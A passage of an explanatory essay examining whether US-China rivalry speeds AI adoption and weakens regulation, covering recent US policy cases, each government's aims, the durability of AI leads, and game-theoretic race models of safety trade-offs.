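# Does US-China rivalry speed the adoption of advanced AI and weaken its regulation?

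## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in both countries, more loudly in Washington than in Beijing, describe it as a contest their side must not lose. Many observers claim that this rivalry makes both governments hurry AI into hospitals, factories and armies, and waive or postpone rules they would otherwise apply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of "a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation" and quotes President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as an example of this attitude. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the belief behind such deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later".

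In public, the belief usually takes the form of a race argument, that a government should drop or delay a rule because a rival country would otherwise gain the lead. Senator Ted Cruz used it in May 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, collect this and several similar statements, and argue that the race is largely an illusion because AI has no finish line and knowledge leaks quickly to whoever is behind. They may be right, but the claim examined here concerns the race argument's effects, and governments can act on a mistaken belief.

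Adoption is the spread of a technology into use by firms, public bodies and households, as distinct from its invention. Economists also call it diffusion. Regulatory caution is a government's readiness to require tests, approvals, limits or liability before or during the use of a technology. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can speed adoption, although people often assume that more of one means less of the other. On this view, evidence that rivalry speeds adoption is not evidence that it weakens regulation.

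### The four links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. Leaders believe that their country is in a race with the other over AI.
2. The belief makes them value speed more than they otherwise would.
3. They therefore waive rules or promote use.
4. Adoption speeds up, or safeguards weaken, as a result.

A chain of this kind can be much less likely to hold than any one of its links. If, for some decision, each of the four links has an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has only about a 41 per cent chance of holding (0.8⁴).

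A hypothetical case shows where the link between rivalry and faster adoption or weaker regulation can fail. A company has built software that reads chest scans for early lung cancer, and the health regulator wants an eighteen-month hospital trial before approving it. The health minister learns that hospitals in the rival country already use something similar, and comes to believe that her country is in a race. She may still see no reason to hurry, because if the rival's software misses tumours, the country that tested properly will sell its product to everyone else. Or she may want to hurry but find that the law leaves approval to the regulator, who refuses. Or the regulator may waive the trial, which weakens safeguards, but adoption barely increases because insurers will not pay for the scans and radiologists do not trust an untested product.

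The minister could just as easily keep the trial, pay to run it in more hospitals so that it finishes sooner, and buy licences for every public hospital on the day of approval. Rivalry would then have sped up adoption without reducing caution.

In Washington, belief in an AI race with China has not always led the government to waive regulation. In January 2025 the news site Axios reported that President Joe Biden's officials had said in private conversations that they calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting there first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) both quote the passage. Yet in 2023 the same administration had ordered developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI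 Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump, who also speaks of a race with China, repealed that order on his first day in office. Both administrations held the belief, so it cannot by itself explain why one imposed the rule and the other removed it, though it may have worked together with something that did differ, such as party ideology.

### Developing, adopting and arming

Developing a model means designing and training it, while adopting it means using it regularly. Different rules affect each. At a Senate hearing analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. If such rules slowed anything, it would be adoption rather than development. A licence requirement for training large models would mainly affect development.

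The two countries may also be competing for different things. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, the country's main blueprint for AI, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) and focuses on spreading applications through industry. Much American talk of a race is about who builds the most capable system first. Evidence of haste in building such systems is weak evidence of how quickly clinics or factories adopt them.

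*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a strict definition of "arms race" that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Two or more states must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 per cent a year rather than the usual 4 to 5 per cent. The growth must also come from the rivalry "and not from domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry". AI did not meet the spending condition. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for US military AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a later interview with him, puts the share at roughly 1 per cent and reports that he prefers the term "adoption competition". Wallace's condition about domestic causes matters more here than the percentages, because ruling out such causes is also the hard part of showing that rivalry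 weakens regulation.

Commercial competition differs from military competition in its stakes and in how success is measured. CEPA, a Washington think tank, proposes judging companies by revenue and market share, and countries by national income and market share. When sales are at stake, a government can weigh a safety rule against lost revenue, as it does for medicines or cars, but a government that fears military defeat may accept almost any risk to avoid it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was talking about military AI when he said, in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it). His words are not evidence of how officials approach AI in banking or schools.

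### Ways to loosen rules and to push use

The government can loosen a rule most plainly by repealing it for everyone. A waiver leaves the rule in place but excuses a particular product, project or agency from it. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) uses "waiver" where Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone and "exemption" where that authority is only implied. In its broad sense, "waiver" covers both. The report comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and it also recommends that agencies consider waivers for applicants who can achieve a rule's purpose by other means. Such waivers don't make regulation less cautious, so a simple count of waivers would be a misleading measure of how much regulation has weakened.

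Governments can also delay a rule or soften it before it takes effect. According to Abiri, China softened its measures on generative AI in July 2023 by dropping the draft's blanket licensing requirement from the final version, though it kept security assessments and strict content rules.

Preemption means that federal law displaces US state laws. Stricter state laws survive floor preemption but not the fuller kind. Google has asked for federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The effect of preemption on caution depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws, which could be a strict national standard or nothing. The federal government can also press states in other ways. Quartz describes a threat to withhold federal funds from states that regulate AI.

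Weak enforcement is the hardest to see, since the text of the law stays the same while inspectors stop visiting or prosecutors decline cases.

A government can promote AI use by buying AI for its own offices (procurement), paying others to buy it (subsidy), or setting targets that officials and state-owned firms must meet. It can also order its use, as Hegseth did when he told the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems. The same document can both promote AI use and regulate it. An executive order that the White House drafted in the spring of 2026 combined a review of new models with wider AI deployment in government, hospitals, banks and utilities, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trump shelved the order, which held back both the review and the wider deployment.

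### Rivalry among other causes

That order shows why a stated reason is weak evidence. The draft set up a voluntary scheme under which developers would show advanced models to the government before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that one version allowed up to 90 days for this, while some companies wanted closer to 14. Trump called off the signing on 21 May 2026, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the country was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. If that was his real reason, he delayed a safeguard because of rivalry.

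Other explanations for the postponement emerged immediately. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Semafor's sources said Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had talked the White House out of the signing, though PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly disputed applying pressure. Some people told the news site Nextgov that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Trump made his remarks about the postponement at an event about loosening a federal rule on refrigerants (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*), which suggests that his taste for deregulation does not depend on an AI race.

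Several of these accounts can be true at once, even of one person. Fortune (2026) describes Sacks as believing that federal regulation would harm innovation and hurt American technology companies, and that the United States is in a potentially existential race with China. If any one of these beliefs was enough to make him telephone the president, he would have called even without the race, however sincerely he believed in it. The useful test is whether the government would have made the same decision at the same time if China had not been a serious competitor.

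By 2 June Trump had issued an order after all, asking companies for up to 30 days of review, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The review is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Competition with China had hardly changed in twelve days, so it cannot by itself explain both the cancellation and the reversal. It might explain why the review is shorter than the 90 days in one draft, but so might the companies' wish for 14 days.

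Lobbying is a further complication, because it can be an alternative explanation to the race or a way of spreading the race argument. Transformer reports that OpenAI's submission on the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including one on copyright. That looks like a sales technique, but a source told Responsible Statecraft that lobbyists use the China argument because it works, and if it does, policymakers are partly persuaded by fear of China. Arbel and Tokson allow for both possibilities when they say that a race can put laboratories under real pressure or supply "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Counting speeches that mention China will not distinguish between the two. Some speakers also bring up China for a different purpose. One company head quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* warned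 senators against copying Chinese regulation, which is an argument about the kind of state Americans want and doesn't depend on there being a race.

Haste also has domestic causes. Scharre describes how schedule pressure led the development programme for the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline.

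There is less public evidence of motives for China. Abiri notes that outsiders must infer Beijing's motives from public messages and successive versions of rules, since there are no open hearings. Economic need is also a strong competing explanation there. Transformer describes the most urgent aims of AI+ as boosting the economy and coping with demographic change, and a government with those worries would promote AI even without a US rivalry.

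Some patterns would nonetheless favour rivalry as the cause. One is a loosening of rules that follows a Chinese or American advance and wasn't planned before it. The repeal of Biden's order fails this test because it came on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks cited the model afterwards as proof that repeal had been right. It would also be some evidence if a government relaxed rules only where the rival competes, or if politicians who normally favour regulation made an exception for AI. Whether a politician's foreign policy seems consistent with a fear of losing to the rival is weaker evidence. Sacks, who fears losing to China, has argued for letting Chinese AI run on American chips, but this fits his definition of winning, which is having the world run on American technology.

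### What each kind of evidence can show

A game-theoretic model can show that rivalry would lower safety if certain assumptions held. The usual assumption is that a competitor slows itself down by putting effort into safety. Establishing whether the United States and China fit the assumptions requires evidence from outside the model.

Statistics on many countries and technologies can show whether adoption tends to be faster when states compete. They come closest to testing whether rivalry speeds AI adoption, but most of the technologies they cover are old, and because they measure use, they provide little evidence about which safeguards governments gave up.

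Historians of earlier technology races can compare what officials told each other in private with what they said in public. But there are few cases, and writers tend to choose the famous ones, which are famous partly because the rivalry was intense.

Experiments are better at establishing cause. If a researcher gives a message about China to a randomly chosen half of the participants, the researcher can attribute the difference between the two groups' answers to the message. This isolates the effect of beliefs about China on people's priorities. But a president, who has advisers, donors and a legislature to satisfy, may not respond as a survey participant does. Simulated races have the same limit.

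Laws, waivers, targets and budgets show what governments did and when. They are the only direct evidence of decisions, but their explanations of motive are usually missing or self-serving. Comparing the two countries helps a little. Where both governments regulate the same product, such as driverless cars, any lasting differences in how they do so must have another cause, since both face the same rivalry.

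## What each government stands to gain from adopting AI first

The American and Chinese governments want different things from AI, and only some of those things depend on adopting it first. Extra output from American factories is worth about the same to the US Treasury whether Chinese factories adopt AI before or after them. Better software for a fighter aircraft is worth much less if the opposing air force has it too. Political scientists would call the factory output an absolute gain and the military advantage a relative one. A government would want absolute gains even if it had no rivals, so the claim that rivalry drives policy rests mainly on relative gains.

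### What Washington wants

The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, and the federal government collects around 17 per cent of that as revenue. If AI raised output by 1 per cent and the government collected the same share of the increase, the Treasury would receive about $50 billion more each year without raising any tax rate. This gives a government with large deficits a reason to adopt AI regardless of its rivalry with China.

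Rivalry with China matters more to the other benefits that officials expect. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicts that the country with the biggest AI sector will set the world's standards for the technology and gain from it both economically and militarily (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). Setting standards is a relative gain because standards favour firms whose products already meet them, and other countries find it expensive to switch once they have built around them. Militarily, officials hope for better intelligence gathering, cyber operations and planning. Some Democrats also fear losing these benefits. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere".

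Some officials use fear of China to defend restrictions on chip sales, while others use it to justify exports. In May 2025, for example, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

Firms that would profit from light rules have encouraged this way of thinking. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Anthropic's request that the government remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". But both companies also asked for federal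 agencies able to assess powerful models quickly, so not all their requests were for less oversight.

### What Beijing wants

China's working-age population has been falling for more than a decade. If the number of workers falls by 1 per cent a year, each remaining worker has to produce about 1 per cent more to keep total output constant. Software and robots that raise output per worker are therefore valuable to Beijing regardless of what the United States does. So is industrial upgrading, the move from assembling cheap goods to designing and making sophisticated ones. China already leads in building AI into physical machines, while the United States leads in software, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026).

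Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology is different, because it comes directly from the rivalry. Washington restricts the chips that Chinese firms can buy, and in April 2025 President Xi Jinping urged officials to master "core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software". Brookings says Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain and to get more out of each chip. This aim can slow adoption, because a hospital that has to wait for scarce Chinese chips when it could have bought American ones will start using AI later.

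Two other Communist Party aims work against rapid adoption. The party wants political control over what chatbots tell people, and it has accepted delays to keep it. Baidu, the Chinese search company, waited roughly six months to release its ERNIE Bot while regulators completed a security assessment, according to Chinese media reports that Abiri cites second-hand. The party also wants stable employment. China's youth unemployment rate reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, after which the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months. China may run short of workers in the 2040s, but its graduates need jobs now, and an official who automates a city's offices too quickly may face protests.

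Abiri therefore sees a narrower Regulation Sacrifice in China than in the United States, as one would expect from a government that values control even more than speed.

### Why wide use may matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has a theory about which of these gains shift power between countries. His 2024 article, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, and his book of the same year, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, examine how general-purpose technologies affect the rise and fall of great powers. These are technologies that, like electricity, keep improving, have uses in almost every industry and lead to further inventions.

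Ding argues against the older leading-sectors theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries before anyone else and collecting the profits. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of his book for the International Monetary Fund, Ding thinks long-run growth comes from adoption across many sectors. Such adoption takes decades because firms have to retrain their staff and reorganise their work before they get much out of the technology.

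Ding's historical cases are the three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated synthetic dyes and other new chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, and Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to American firms using computers more widely. In each case he traces the difference to institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. But three revolutions are a small sample, and the United States also had a huge internal market and plenty of raw materials.

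Ding's theory implies that releasing the best model first matters less than most talk of a race suggests. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption and on building AI into physical systems. But Ding also argues, in an interview with The Wire China, that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If he is right on both points, China has chosen the better strategy but is less able to carry it out.

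How much a government gains by putting speed before trust depends largely on whether early accidents slow later adoption. Suppose two countries introduce the same medical AI system. The hasty country skips testing and starts at once, but some early accidents make doctors wary, and the share of hospitals using the system grows by 3 percentage points a year. The careful country spends a year on tests, after which its share grows by 4 points a year. Four years after the hasty country started, both have reached 12 per cent. After about seven and a half years, the careful country has also used the system more in total. Without the accidents, if both shares grow by 4 points a year, the hasty country keeps its one-year lead until all its hospitals have the system.

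The value of caution depends on how much testing makes people more willing to use AI, which Ding's theory does not settle. He recommends training people rather than safety rules. A minister who accepts the theory could instead decide against caution, reasoning that countries are competing to adopt AI, and waive rules on hospitals and banks so that its use spreads sooner.

### Is there a race?

Evidence of a contest is easy to find. As early as 2018, Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and China's ambassador to the United Nations later accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, accept that the United States is competing with China but count at least five races. These include races to innovate, to integrate AI into the economy and into national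 security organisations, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could lead in one and trail in another.

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because military AI has no endpoint comparable to the moon landing. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer or permanently disable the other country. They also think that a leader who speeds up may speed up the follower too. OpenAI kept quiet about how its o1 model worked when it released it in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer, were worth building. DeepSeek released one four months later.

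Arbel and Tokson are right that AI competition has no finish line, but this supports less than they suggest. Supermarkets compete for customers every week without a finish line, and some still cut corners. The pressure to weaken regulation depends on how much a government thinks it would lose by being behind for a while. Arbel and Tokson's better argument is that it would lose little, so an American lead in AI is worth having in the same way as a lead in any other industry.

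Rendall and colleagues argue more specifically that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Chinese officials do not talk publicly as if they were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They doubt that even the US government has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

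This is evidence about public behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, and a secret programme would leave little trace. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Even if their claim is right, China could ignore superintelligence and still hurry AI into its factories to overtake the United States.

Many scholars of international politics would argue that capabilities matter more than declared intentions. Leaders can lie about their plans, and their successors can change them, but it takes years to build laboratories, train engineers and develop a supply of chips. On this view, Washington should prepare for what China could do with its laboratories even if Xi has no interest in superintelligence today.

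The argument for judging a rival by its capabilities rather than its assurances is a good reason not to relax merely because Chinese officials sound relaxed. But the comparison has to include all capabilities, and Abiri cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese planners who apply the same reasoning to the United States will conclude that they have to hurry, and American planners will then see them hurrying. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can become self-fulfilling in this way, and Rendall and colleagues share the worry. The argument mainly supports stronger defences and better intelligence, and gives a government little reason to exempt a hospital's diagnostic software from testing.

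### How long a lead lasts

Abiri rejects all three premises that must hold for the Regulation Sacrifice to be worthwhile. The first is that extra speed now would produce a lead that rivals couldn't soon erase. The second is that safety rules slow developers enough to matter. The third is that the security benefits of arriving first would exceed the dangers of hurried deployment.

Leads in building models seem to be short. Stanford's AI Index, which Abiri uses, compares the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The American lead there shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The MMLU figure exaggerates the change because the best models were nearing the maximum score,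 which left little room for them to differ. Measuring the gap in time avoids that problem, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months in 2026, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. Washington was tightening its chip controls during the same period.

A follower can copy the leader in several ways. Researchers publish their methods and change jobs, and some firms release their models for anyone to download. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this to its models, in more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, but if its figures are roughly right, the copying took place on a large scale.

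A government that waits also pays less for AI. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (short pieces of text). A health ministry that waited those two years could have bought the same capability for less than a hundredth of the price and learned from other countries' mistakes.

Wide adoption of AI is much harder for a country that is behind to copy than a model, which it can download in an afternoon. Adoption also takes nurses who know when to distrust the model and factories that managers have reorganised around it. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, as technologies in which leads have lasted for decades. They attribute those leads to capital, industrial capacity and know-how that nobody has written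 down. Wide adoption of AI requires much the same things. A government competing with a rival therefore has a better reason to speed up adoption than to speed up the release of new models, although waiving safety tests would not supply the trained staff that adoption requires.

Leads in building AI models are short-lived, but self-improving AI could be an exception. If each improvement made the next one come faster, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns in AI have so far diminished. Each equal step in performance has required multiplying the computing power, and the supply of chips and electricity would eventually limit even a system that redesigned itself. Nobody knows whether that pattern will hold. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a sudden acceleration seriously, and think fear of a rival's decisive advantage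 could push otherwise responsible governments to cut corners.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a large lead in AI so that it could later use part of that lead to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a government that would choose to use its lead this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. A lead of two or three months would also leave little time for safety work.

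Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers down comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision, and it authorised those firms about 40 per cent faster than usual. But the regulator chose the firms, and may have picked the ones that were easiest to approve. Abiri concedes that some rules are costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

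His example from medicine is more useful to a government that wants to move quickly. Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. In the decade to 2022 the median was about 9.9 months, and companies still had to show that their drugs were safe and effective.

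## Formal models of safety in a race between rivals

Most formal models of an AI race assume a safety-speed trade-off, in which work on safety slows a competitor down, although American drug regulators sped up their reviews without dropping their safety standards. Under this assumption, researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to calculate how far competition lowers safety below the level each side would choose alone. The players are usually teams or states that build a powerful system themselves, so most of the models don't include a regulator between the government and users of AI such as hospitals.

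### How much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

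A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility ("enmity" in the paper). At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. It compares two payoffs:

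- If it accepts second place, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the rival expects s(1 − e).
- If it overtakes by the smallest possible margin, its own AI works with a probability just under s − D, so it expects about s − D.

The rival therefore overtakes when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can choose safety of up to D/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

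With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.4, the leader can set safety as high as 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 without giving the rival a reason to overtake. At that level the rival's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it overtakes (0.5 − 0.2) or stays second (0.5 × 0.6). If hostility rises to 1, the leader's maximum safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent with the same technology and lead. If hostility is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

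Neither team has to plan this outcome. If the leader starts at a safety level of 0.9, with hostility at 0.4, the rival expects a payoff of 0.54 from finishing second and almost 0.7 from overtaking, so it cuts safety to overtake. The leader then cuts safety to get back in front, the rival responds the same way, and the cuts stop only when the leader reaches 0.5.

In this model, rivals cut safety only if they are hostile to each other. But no one can measure D or e for the United States and China, so the model shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

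### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster when chance decides how capable each team is. They draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot and that a team gains little ground by cutting safety. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
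|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make matters worse because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. With five teams in the race, it seldom wins, so it expects less harm from being reckless. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

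The model includes the number of teams but not their nationality. If China left the race, several American companies would still be competing with each other, and the model would still predict some loss of safety. The share of that loss caused by US-China rivalry depends on how much more an American company minds losing to a Chinese company than to another American one.

More surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that knows nothing about any team's capability cannot tell that a rival is close behind, so it has less reason to cut safety. American and Chinese developers can test many of each other's models, so their situation is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

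Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about a rival's capabilities can lower or raise risk. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Overall, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a much better chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, which is as decisive as a race can be. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and accept more risk than it would if it knew the truth. Officials in Washington or Beijing can therefore lower safety by exaggerating the other side's progress.

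### When safer technology invites more risk

States in a real race can also wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states whose knowledge of a strategic technology grows over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

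Safety research can make a disaster more likely. In the draft's example where hostility is 0.3 and one state is ahead of the other, both states can hold back from using the most powerful version if it has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If researchers reduce that chance to 16 per cent, both states will use it at every stage of the race, because the risk has become worth taking. The race as a whole is then more likely to end in disaster, even though each use is safer.

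This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. It happens without rivalry, as when drivers with seat belts go a little faster, but competition strengthens it. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a related model. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies use it to build more capable and riskier systems. But the group thinks the case where a breakthrough increases risk is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", since it depends on restrictive assumptions.

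Modeling Cooperation also describes a case in which safety research always helps. Developers who already push performance as far as they practically can have no way to turn extra safety into extra performance, so a safer technique makes their systems safer. Small safety improvements are most likely to reduce risk less than expected when developers have been holding back performance out of caution. A government could prevent some of this by setting a maximum acceptable risk, because developers could not then use the gain in safety to build a more dangerous product.

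The models disagree about whether a close race is more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead always allows more safety. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer when hostility is high and the trailing state has technology good enough to gamble on. That state deploys early because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. When hostility is moderate or the trailing state is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

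American controls on chip sales to China aim to widen the gap. The first model implies that they should allow American developers to be more careful, but the second implies that they could make Chinese developers more reckless if China is hostile enough and its AI systems are good enough. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their result as advice to widen or narrow such gaps. In their model, higher hostility never lowers the risk of disaster, and they suggest that reducing hostility may work better.

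### When rules help and when they do harm

Governments and companies often copy whoever seems to be doing well, without working out the best strategy. Evolutionary game theory models this by letting successful strategies spread through a population of players. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a race of many rounds with a large prize at the end. Careful players pay for safety work in each round. Reckless players skip it and move s times as fast, but with probability p they lose everything they have gained.

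Two careful players share the prize. Two reckless players also share it and reach it s times as fast, but each loses its share with probability p. When the prize is close and much larger than the gains along the way, each reckless player can expect about s(1 − p) times as much per unit of time as a careful one. Both players therefore do better by being careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. If reckless players are 1.5 times as fast, p must exceed 33 per cent.

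Players may not become careful even when it would be better for all of them. A careful player gets half the prize against another careful player and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless player gets the whole prize against a careful player and half against another reckless one. Its total over the two cases is three times as large, before allowing for speed and risk. Care therefore spreads only when 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, where s is the reckless player's speed relative to a careful one and p is its risk of disaster. If reckless players are 1.5 times as fast, the risk must be above 78 per cent for care to spread.

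When the danger is between 33 and 78 per cent, players gradually become reckless even though they would all be better off being careful, so a rule that enforces care helps them. Above 78 per cent, the danger is enough to make them careful without a rule. Below 33 per cent, all the players are better off being reckless, so a rule against it harms them. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent because a single reckless team can take the prize from the rest.

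The lower threshold makes deregulation look better than it should, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the players' average gains. That measure leaves out patients, drivers and neighbouring countries. A risk worth taking for two competing companies may do more harm than good when the people their products injure are included.

The results change when the prize is far off and gains in each round matter more. Under the paper's standard values, if unsafe work is discovered half the time and the careful competitor then takes the whole market for that round, careful behaviour spreads at any level of risk. It does so even when the risk is below about 33 per cent, where both players would earn more if both took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that governments in this position should monitor less and encourage bolder innovation. A long contest for regular gains can therefore produce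 too much caution, the opposite of what the usual race argument predicts.

Regulators seldom know how risky a new technology is until people are using it, so they may punish risk-taking where it does good. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests letting competitors choose whether to sign a binding promise to be safe. Signatories who break the promise are punished, but competitors who refuse to sign can take risks openly. A careful competitor can sign on condition that its rival does too, and move fast if the rival refuses. In the middle range of risk, this produces more safety than punishment alone.

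In the 2021 model, either an outside institution, such as the United Nations, or the partner that kept its word can punish a cheat. The partner does this by giving up some of its own speed to slow the cheat down. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let an outside body punish it, so punishment would probably have to come from the rival government, and each government would need to find out whether the other had cheated.

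### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which of two simple games they resemble. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best to hurry whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were cautious. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to be cautious if the other is too, but is tempted to hurry if it expects the other to hurry. The payoffs below are illustrative.

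| What happens | Your payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Your payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides are cautious | 3 | 4 |
| You hurry and your rival is cautious | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides hurry | 2 | 2 |
| You are cautious and your rival hurries | 1 | 1 |

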